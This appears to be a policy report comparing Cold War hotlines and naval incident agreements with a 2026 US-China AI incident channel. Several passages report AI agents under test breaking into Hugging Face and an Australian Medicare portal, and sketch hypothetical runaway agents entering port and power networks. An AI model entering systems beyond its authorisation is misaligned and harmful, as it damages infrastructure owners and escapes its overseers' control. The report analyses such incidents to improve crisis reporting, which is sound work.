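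Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who has studied what "nuclear learning" can mean, argues that anyone who wants to reduce the chance of nuclear war should look for learning that both sides share. India's experience shows that when only one government learns restraint, its rival may conclude that it will tolerate a lot, and the first government may then abandon its restraint. In AI, suppose Washington learned from a false alarm to wait a day before answering any cyberattack. Both countries would be safer if Beijing had also learned to wait, but if Beijing had learned only that Washington waits, it might try more intrusions.

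### How long governments take

Nye wrote his later essay because he thought governments facing cyberattacks were repeating the early nuclear years, with thinking about cyber strategy at a stage comparable to that of nuclear strategy in 1950. Governments had learned slowly and incompletely about nuclear weapons, and they reached agreements on the arms race itself only in the third decade of the nuclear age. New technology kept making the first strategies obsolete. In 1946 strategists assumed that atomic bombs would stay scarce, but within about a decade hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles had made that assumption useless.

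Advances in AI could make a strategy outdated sooner than in the Cold War. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow took about eight months to sign the hotline agreement, in June 1963. Researchers often measure AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubled every four months, it would quadruple in the time it took to reach the hotline agreement.

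| Cold War interval | Length | Doublings | What a one-hour task would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis to hotline agreement | 8 months | 2 | 4 hours |
| China's first nuclear test to its war scare | 5 years | 15 | 16 years of one person's work |
| Missile crisis to agreement on nuclear accidents | 9 years | 27 | 67,000 years of one person's work |

The first row means officials who began negotiating after an AI crisis would finish with more capable agents in use than the ones that had frightened them. If they had defined a serious incident by what an agent could do in an afternoon, they might have to revise the definition almost immediately. The problem would be milder with a doubling time of seven months, since the factor over the same eight months would be 2.2.

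The absurd last row is a reason not to push the comparison far. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue for nine years, or what a 67,000-year task would be. Task length also doesn't measure danger, and an agent that can work four times as long isn't four times as likely to start a war. Nor does a hotline go out of date the way a limit on missiles does. The one set up in 1963 was still in service when the superpowers had many times more missiles.

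American negotiators had proposed better emergency communications in April 1962, half a year before the Cuban missile crisis, so the eight months between the crisis and the hotline agreement don't measure how long it took to recognize the need for one. Officials already had the idea, and the crisis gave their leaders a reason to hurry. On that reading, Washington and Beijing can save time by preparing the text of an agreement now, even if they are not yet frightened enough to sign it.

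### Learning by repetition

Rivals can also learn without a crisis, and Nye points to repeated dealings between governments that expect to keep meeting. The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. Suppose two governments each score 3 in a year when both keep an agreement and 1 when both break it. If only one breaks it, that government scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single year, each does better by breaking the agreement.

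Now let the game go on to another year with probability *w*, and let each government respond to cheating by never cooperating again. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total, while cheating is worth 5 at once and then 1 a year, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping it is at least as good when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ 0.5.

If the chance of another year is 90 per cent, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 40 per cent, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

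AI may differ most from cyber espionage in how long the rivals expect to compete. American and Soviet leaders came to expect a rivalry lasting decades. A government that thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate permanently expects only a few more rounds of competition, so it has little reason to earn a reputation for keeping its word. The United States and China would learn to cooperate through repeated dealings only if both expected the contest to last.

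Cyber espionage has since provided a modest test. In 2011 Nye saw little reason for China to stop stealing commercial secrets, since it gained far more than it lost by doing so, but he thought that retaliation and discussion might slowly produce some rules. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and the following year it threatened sanctions. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own firms, though the two countries had not come close to war. By 2018, however, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Pressure had apparently produced simple learning, in which China changed its calculation for a while but not its goals.

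### What the incidents of 2026 taught

For years nuclear strategists had little besides theory to learn from. Alain Enthoven, a young civilian at the Pentagon in the early 1960s, told a general who was disputing war plans with him, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Nye observes that cyberattacks are different because there are many small ones, from which defenders can see what works.

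Incidents with AI agents have also led to simple learning without a disaster. OpenAI now searches its old test runs for break-ins, and one of its executives has come to favour earlier reporting.

There is less evidence that governments have learned restraint. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up an AI incident channel, about two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That is faster than the eight months between the Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 hotline agreement, but the channel has not been set up yet. The two presidents were also preparing a summit and wanted something to announce anyway, so the timing doesn't establish that the incidents changed either government's mind.

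Judging by their public statements and actions, the US and Chinese governments drew overlapping lessons from the summer. Washington obtained promises from its companies, while Beijing complained about late disclosure and named American models as a threat to its infrastructure. Both seem to accept that agents can get out of control and that someone should report it when they do, but they may disagree about whose agents are the problem.

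In Nye's terms, the two governments may have begun to learn about control problems. They don't yet share a belief about the AI equivalent of proliferation, since Chinese companies still publish strong models. There is hardly any sign of complex learning about arms-race stability, because Washington is still trying to lengthen its lead.

Cohen's theory would predict little learned restraint in 2026, because no president spent a night that year expecting war. The theory also suggests that a frightening AI incident might teach less than the Cuban crisis did. Khrushchev had sent the missiles himself and could withdraw them. A president whose country was endangered by a private company's AI agent might feel little control over the danger, and so might not become more careful. Taking control of the companies might serve him better, but that is a different lesson from restraint toward a rival.

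A long run of harmless incidents could even make officials complacent. Officials who have seen many intrusions end in an apology may treat the next one the same way, even if it has reached a power grid.

### Whether history can replace experience

Cohen doubts that any amount of reading can substitute for fear in teaching restraint. In his cases, Khrushchev, Mao and Musharraf learned from their own crises, although two of them could have studied earlier ones. Reading does seem to have helped Kennedy. By the 1962 missile crisis he had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began, and during the crisis he told his brother Robert that he didn't want anyone to write a similar book about that October. But Kennedy was also frightened, so his case doesn't show what effect the book alone would have had.

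Reagan and Gorbachev are better evidence, because they went further than any leaders before them in cutting nuclear arms and neither had handled the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Gorbachev often said that the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident had shown him what a nuclear war would mean. Both men had other reasons to want arms cuts, including the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy, so nobody can say how much the film or the accident contributed. Still, something other than a confrontation with a rival can apparently shake a leader.

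A demonstration would be the closest AI equivalent to the weapons tests that impressed an earlier generation. Engineers could build a copy of a city's power network, release an AI agent into it, and have senior officials from both countries watch how long their own experts took to regain control. Nye would want military officers to attend too. Early in the talks on limiting long-range missiles, Soviet officers complained that the Americans were discussing military secrets in front of Soviet civilians, who had never heard them from their own side. The talks thus informed one part of the Soviet government about another. Chinese and American officials might likewise learn from such a demonstration what their own companies and armed forces had not told them.

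## How well hotlines and military-incident agreements have worked

On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private message offering a way out of the Cuban missile crisis. Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it. Before Kennedy's advisers had drafted a reply, a tougher message arrived, demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The advisers had to guess which message reflected what Khrushchev now wanted. When he gave way on 28 October, he had Moscow radio broadcast his answer because the official channels were so slow.

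### A line that carried only text

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the line opened that August. The agreement, republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), required each side to keep its end working and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. FAS also quotes the American view that the line should generally be for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

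The hotline was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone shown in films. Each leader wrote in his own language, translators at the other end worked from the exact words, and advisers could discuss a message before anyone answered it. On a telephone, an interpreter would have had to choose words instantly, and a leader might have reacted to a tone of voice.

Operators tested the hotline every hour, so each government knew that the equipment worked and that someone was on duty at the other end. For these tests, the Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. The encryption used random keys that each side delivered through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its best codes.

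### What the messages did in three wars

The hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached the Pentagon in 12 minutes, according to The Liberty Incident, a researcher's website. By the same account, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara then learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House.

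President Johnson and Kosygin exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In the State Department's summary of the exchange, Kosygin wanted Johnson to restrain Israel. Johnson assured him that the United States wanted the war to end quickly and asked him to urge Egypt and Syria to show restraint.

The most useful message concerned an accident. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to the ship, because Soviet forces nearby might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, calls this a very successful use of the line. Nobody knows whether Soviet commanders would have misread the flight,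 but the message gave Moscow information it needed and could not easily have obtained in time.

On 10 June Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria. Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast, and a ceasefire took hold that day. The messages let each leader see how worried the other was, but Israel's military success and the pressure on it to stop probably did more to end the war.

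Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet use of the Moscow–Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis. They argue that Moscow used it much more broadly than was intended in the 1963 agreement, and that it works less well when ordinary diplomacy can't keep up. Thompson gave an example from 6 June, when Johnson had to point out to Kosygin that their ambassadors at the United Nations had already agreed on a short ceasefire resolution. Thompson thought the Russians had a communications problem.

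In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. On 23 October Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was violating a ceasefire, and President Nixon promised to end the fighting, but it continued. The next day Brezhnev warned, through his ambassador in Washington rather than over the hotline, that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own. The United States put its forces worldwide on higher alert. The confrontation ended when the Soviet Union accepted a peacekeeping force without superpower troops and the United States pressed Israel to let supplies reach a trapped Egyptian army. Nixon had learned early through the hotline that Brezhnev was angry, but this did not prevent the alert.

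The hotline had even less effect in 1979. On 28 December, Jimmy Carter used it to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan, and a reply arrived early the next day, UPI (1979) reported. Carter had called the invasion "a clear threat to the peace", according to Alpha History, a history website. In the CPSU Politburo's *Reply to an appeal of President Carter about the issue of Afghanistan* (1979), Brezhnev rejected Carter's assessment entirely, and Soviet troops stayed for nine more years. Moscow had decided to invade knowing that Washington would object, so there was no misunderstanding for the hotline to clear up.

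### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly followed each other at close range, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 Soviet warships bumped the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying past an American aircraft carrier. A captain who expected an attack could easily have opened fire in such an encounter.

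The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two navies negotiated and their governments signed in May 1972, dealt with this behaviour directly:

- Ships had to keep clear of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvres that would hinder them.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
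- Ships had to use agreed signals to show what they were doing.
- Each side had to warn mariners, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger them.

The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit the size of either navy, set a minimum distance between ships or cover submerged submarines. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés instead of sending diplomatic protests. Delegations of naval officers also met every year to review the incidents, often with photographs and charts. They could discuss a captain's mistake as a professional matter without settling whose foreign policy was right. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although a quarrel over the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 review.

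By a commonly cited count, dangerous incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that they were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Both navies had an interest in presenting their agreement as a success, and better relations in the 1970s may explain some of the early improvement. But relations were very poor in 1983, and the Soviet navy had grown and sailed more widely, so there were probably more encounters. If encounters had doubled, the 60 per cent fall in dangerous incidents would mean a fall of 80 per cent per encounter. The evidence for the agreement is stronger than the evidence for the hotline, because encounters at sea were frequent enough to show a trend.

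The agreement worked less well when one side wanted a collision. In February 1988 two American warships entered waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. Washington said international law allowed the passage. The following year the two governments agreed on how to interpret that law. This removed the cause of the dispute, which better signalling could not have done.

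### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998 and announced a secure telephone link between their presidents that April. The MMCA provided for meetings on safety at sea, as the American–Soviet agreement had, but had no comparable rules. The two militaries agreed on a defence telephone line in 2008, non-binding rules for encounters in 2014 and a video link in 2015.

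*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes what happened when Americans tried to reach Beijing during crises. Not all the attempts used hotlines, but they show how Beijing tends to respond.

| Year | What happened | Who tried to talk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton | Jiang Zemin refused his call for several days |
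| 2001 | An American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter | The US ambassador in Beijing | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | American sailors, by radio | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Beijing feared an American attack before the US election | General Milley, on the defence line | He reassured his Chinese counterpart |
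| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Defense Secretary Austin and Milley | Neither could reach his counterpart |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Austin, on the defence line | China's defence minister refused the call |

The list of failures comes mostly from American complaints, and answered calls rarely make news. Still, it includes several of the most serious incidents since 1998. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's Indo-Pacific coordinator, said in 2021 that the hotline had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours".

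Beijing also suspended routine meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. By contrast, the American and Soviet navies kept their talks going through most of their governments' disputes.

The 2014 US–China rules for air and sea encounters do not appear to have reduced dangerous incidents as the 1972 US–Soviet agreement did. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. It reported a marked fall after Biden and Xi restored military contacts that November. The rules had not changed, so a political decision in Beijing probably explains much of the fall.

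The two militaries have also announced similar arrangements more than once. A Crisis Communications Working Group met in October 2020 (South China Morning Post, *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention*). In June 2024, the Pentagon welcomed plans for a crisis communication group (DW, *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist*, 2024). When officials met in Washington in November 2026, Diário de Notícias described the meeting as a new group's first (*China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*), while Global Times called it the fourth.

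The meeting followed the Trump–Xi summit in September, after which China announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The two governments had agreed to speed up this work, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Diário de Notícias notes that the Chinese announcement did not explain how the mechanism would work, and that American statements after the summit did not mention it.

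According to a South China Morning Post report summarised by Kommersant, Beijing proposed the memorandum and is keen to sign it, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about what it should cover. The text was still unfinished in early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also attributes the slow progress to differences within the US administration. China is therefore not always the reluctant side in negotiating a communication line, though it has often been reluctant to use one.

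### Why calls go unanswered

The first explanation is that China objects to hotlines for the same reason it objects to making naval encounters safer. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders think both hotlines and codes of conduct embolden Washington and make its operations near China seem legitimate. This explanation fits the 2001 collision, which involved an American spy plane off the Chinese coast. It fits the balloon incident poorly, because the balloon was Chinese and had flown over the United States, so answering Austin's call would not have endorsed an American patrol.

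The Soviet navy had more reason than China's to accept rules, because it and the US Navy followed each other's ships. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, thinks the lack of military parity also keeps China from being as open as the United States. A weaker military may also gain more from keeping its opponent uncertain.

A second explanation is that Chinese officers may want to answer but are not allowed to speak without approval. A senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute told Semafor that Beijing has to approve everything the Chinese military says, at any level. Freeman and McFarland add that an official who talks directly to foreigners risks accusations of foreign influence, so everyone waits for the leadership to decide on a response, which may take days. A live call works poorly in this system because whoever answers has to respond right away.

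This explains delays well. It would account for the 12-hour delay in 2001, and perhaps for Jiang's refusal in 1999 if he needed to consult other leaders first. It is less convincing for 2023, because the defence ministry's statement that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation shows that someone had already decided to refuse.

Beijing may also refuse contact to put pressure on Washington. Freeman and McFarland find that Chinese strategists often describe a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power. If Americans are anxious to talk, Beijing can withhold contact and later offer to restore it in return for better relations. A government would do this only while it thought war was unlikely. That fits the contrast between 2020, when Beijing feared an attack and was willing to listen, and 2023, when it did not fear one.

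The 2020 call does not settle the matter because it also fits the second explanation. Unofficial contacts had already passed Chinese concerns to the Pentagon, so Chinese leaders may have had time to approve the conversation. All three causes could operate at once, and six cases are too few to separate their effects.

### What the explanations predict for AI incidents

The three explanations imply different behaviour on a line about AI incidents, and the behaviour also depends on whose AI agent has got loose.

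| If Beijing stays silent because... | An American agent is inside a Chinese network | A Chinese agent is inside an American network |
|---|---|---|
| ...answering would make American activity seem acceptable | It ignores reassurances and demands an end to the tests that let agents escape | It answers, because it has no American activity to discourage |
| ...officials can't speak before the leadership decides | Officials read the warning quickly but reply hours or days later | The reply takes even longer, because officials must also find the developer and agree on what to admit |
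| ...silence puts pressure on Washington | It stays silent to win concessions, unless it needs American help to stop the agent | It stays silent unless it fears retaliation |

The first explanation should matter less for runaway agents than for naval patrols, because patrols are deliberate. Beijing might still worry that an incident line would give American spies an excuse. If they were caught in a Chinese network, Washington could call the intrusion a runaway experiment and expect Beijing to treat it as an accident. Washington would have the same worry about Chinese spies.

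Beijing's silence does less harm when China is the victim. If an American company knows which Chinese machines its AI agent has entered and how to shut it out, Washington can send that information in one message. Chinese engineers can use it even if Beijing doesn't reply, much as Moscow could use Johnson's message about the *Liberty*. The damage might then stop, though Washington wouldn't know whether Beijing believed the explanation.

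When an agent comes from China, Washington needs a useful response from Beijing, such as the name of the company running the agent or an order to disconnect its servers. In the example of an intruder that could cut off the power six hours after its discovery, a reply that took 12 hours, as in 2001, would come too late. American engineers could still disconnect their own network, but without knowing whether more agents were on the way.

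A text line might help if the problem is that officials lack the authority to reply. Freeman and McFarland endorse Ruhl's suggestion of a text system that lets an official acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. Chinese leaders could also approve certain steps in advance, such as letting a duty officer confirm that a server is in China and order its owner to switch it off. The officer would not have to discuss blame or speak for the government.

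The same system could help show which explanation is right. If lack of authority is the main cause, Beijing should acknowledge messages within minutes once it has approved the procedure, even if full replies take days. If silence is a form of pressure, the acknowledgements should stop during political disputes too, even though the equipment works and officers have permission to use it. The Americans could use regular test messages, like those between Washington and Moscow, to tell whether the line had failed or Beijing had stopped answering.

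## What the United States and China have agreed on AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Each government's official statement covered it in one sentence. The 1963 hotline agreement was more detailed, listing the cities its cable would pass through between Washington and Moscow.

### From Geneva to Washington

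The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about American technology restrictions. The governments issued no joint statement and held no further formal talks on AI before Biden left office.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments announced that they agreed humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing had suspended nuclear arms-control talks only four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan, so it was apparently willing to treat this subject separately. The statement was easier to accept than a limit on weapons because neither side had to give up any weapons or admit inspectors. It also left both free to let AI detect incoming missiles and recommend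 a response.

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI unofficially since 2019, in meetings run by Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Their talks covered AI and nuclear weapons well before the leaders' statement. It is hard to say how much the talks contributed to that statement, since the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment about their own weapons in 2022.

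In the spring of 2026, an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai still discussed whether the two governments could resume official AI talks. Trump visited Beijing that May. Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. A few days later, however, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold an AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

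Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. By 26 September both governments had announced a channel for these alerts.

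China's commerce ministry counts the Manhattan talks as the first AI dialogue and places them under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet often, but also ties it to the trade dispute. If Beijing walked out of the trade talks over a new tariff, the AI talks might stop too. The Incidents at Sea meetings were partly shielded from such disputes because naval officers ran them.

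### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its version as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its version as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
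|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |
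| Military memorandum on crisis communication | No mention | To be concluded as soon as possible |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Bessent himself was still calling the talks the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" on 21 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The new name therefore probably didn't change what the two sides meant to discuss.

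The name could still cause trouble if officials applied the agreement literally. None of the agents that broke into websites in 2026 came close to superintelligence in the researchers' sense, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could argue that the agreement didn't cover it. The White House text doesn't settle the matter, because it applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them. With a written definition of an incident, the difference in names wouldn't matter.

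### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. However, the official Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) carried, doesn't mention an agreement on guardrails or the incident channel. In it, Xi calls for the two sides to communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control.

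Bessent described a more specific agreement to CNBC. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Beijing confirmed this, the agreement would extend the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war. But Xi's published remark is much more general, and Bessent did not explain which actions count as major. So far this is an American account of the agreement, and neither it nor the Chinese account confirms the reported guardrails.

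The next round of the AI dialogue was also due in November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. That article appeared before the meeting was due, so it can't confirm that the meeting took place.

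Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December but mentions no AI agreement for them to sign there. If officials have finished the channel's rules by then, the summit would be a natural occasion to publish them.

### What the channel still lacks

The White House announced the channel without saying when it would start, which incidents would justify a message, or what each side would share, as the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted. In mid-November, The Straits Times reported that experts still wanted clear rules. The table shows what was public by the Shenzhen summit.

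| What a working channel needs | What was public |
|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | Nothing agreed |
| A threshold for sending a warning | The American proposal of national security events, but no agreed threshold |
| Named staff | Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but nobody is named to answer the channel |
| Response times | Nothing |
| Protection of sensitive information | Nothing |
| A route from companies to governments | Some reporting rules in each country, but none written for this channel |

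The governments may have agreed to more in private. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a Chinese source close to the negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The account calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. The two sides could disagree about consequences for failing to report, because Bessent has presented the channel as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty.

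Experts have suggested different definitions of an incident. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would count under Triolo's definition but not under Chan's.

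A threshold based on access lets a government send a warning before any damage is done, but it could produce many warnings. Suppose American agents get into 50 Chinese systems a year, and two of those intrusions are dangerous. Beijing would receive about one warning a week, almost all of them for harmless intrusions, and its officials might stop paying attention. A threshold based on harm would avoid this, but Washington would not send a warning until an agent had done damage, and by then Beijing might already suspect an attack.

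The two governments could combine them by having technical staff exchange brief notices about every known intrusion, with only the dangerous ones going to political leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. She would include deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. A government is unlikely to report its own deliberate attack, but it might warn its rival about one by a criminal group.

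### A warning about a Chinese port

Suppose an American company finds at 9 a.m. in Washington (10 p.m. in Beijing) that one of its AI agents has entered the computer network of a Chinese port and is close to the software that runs the cranes. Sending a message takes seconds, but people have to make several decisions before and after it is sent. The times below are invented.

| Step | Time without agreed rules | Time with agreed rules | What would save the time |
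|---|---|---|---|
| The company decides to tell Washington | 24 hours | 1 hour | A legal duty to report |
| Officials decide whether the incident counts | 12 hours | 30 minutes | A definition and a threshold |
| Intelligence agencies approve the wording | 24 hours | 1 hour | A standard form |
| Washington finds someone in Beijing who can take the message | 8 hours | 15 minutes | A duty officer on the night shift |
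| Beijing finds the port's operator and warns it | 12 hours | 1 hour | Permission to pass on warnings immediately |
| Total | 80 hours | 3 hours 45 minutes | |

If the agent were going to stop the cranes six hours after being discovered, the rules would give the port over two hours to shut it out. Without them, the warning would arrive three days after the cranes stopped. Even the 24 hours allowed for the company may be optimistic, since OpenAI waited 30 days after discovering the Medicare breach to tell Australia.

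The company's decision and the intelligence agencies' approval account for 48 of the 80 hours. Washington could shorten both without negotiating with Beijing, but it would need Beijing's agreement to set a common threshold and to have someone answer at night.

The port's engineers would also want to know how the agent got in, but American spies or the company might prefer to keep that secret. A standard form could cover only the affected machines and a way to shut the agent out, leaving the rest for later.

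### What each government wants

On the day of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). He has also made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China. Bessent's aims fit within those limits. He wants the two countries to avoid misunderstandings and be more open with each other about AI, and his team kept chip export controls out of the September talks.

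Trump added that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", but Xi's public remarks the same day neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Beijing has good reason to oppose a slowdown that would leave it permanently behind, but it might welcome one that applied mainly to the country in the lead.

Beijing's other aims are clearer. On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and opposed turning such subjects into security or political issues, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). The South China Morning Post reported that a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned against an "AI Iron Curtain". Both amount to objections to American technology restrictions. Some Chinese commentators were also suspicious of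 the talks, Asia Times (2026) reported, believing that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared losing its lead and that it would tighten its controls anyway. Washington tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have produced close to the most the relationship can bear. Chan also thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump is more willing to allow talks because Trump believes America is ahead, which suggests that a Chinese breakthrough might end that willingness.

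McGuire is probably right about limits on AI development, which would require one side to give up an advantage. His argument applies less well to the channel's missing rules, because neither country would fall behind by naming a duty officer or agreeing to acknowledge messages within 15 minutes. If they still can't settle such details by the spring, the obstacle will be something other than the race for better models, such as divisions within Washington or Beijing's reluctance to let officials answer without approval.

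In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that the dialogue should cover developers' duties before they release a system. Such duties could prevent some of the incidents the channel is meant to handle. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so duties that begin at release would come too late for such cases.

### What the first message would reveal

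The most informative first use of the line would be a warning from one government about its own company's agent, sent before the other government had noticed anything. Such a warning would show that the company had reported the incident and that officials had agreed to disclose it because they valued a timely warning more than secrecy. A complaint about the other country's agent would show much less, because a government has every reason to complain through any available line.

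Observers would learn most from knowing when the company discovered the incident, when its government heard about it, when the message was sent, and when the other side acknowledged it. A ten-day delay between the discovery and the government hearing about it would suggest weak domestic reporting rules, while the same delay between sending and acknowledgement would suggest a problem with the channel itself. The governments could publish these times later without revealing how the agent had broken in.

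A quick reply from Beijing about a minor accident when relations are friendly would show that the equipment and procedures work, but not that Beijing would answer during a standoff over Taiwan.

The channel might also go unused for a year because there were no serious incidents, because nobody detected them, or because officials chose not to report them. Outside researchers could help determine which explanation is right. In 2026, they found agent activity that companies had not announced. If they found an intrusion above the agreed threshold that the company's government had known about but never reported, the channel would have failed its first test.
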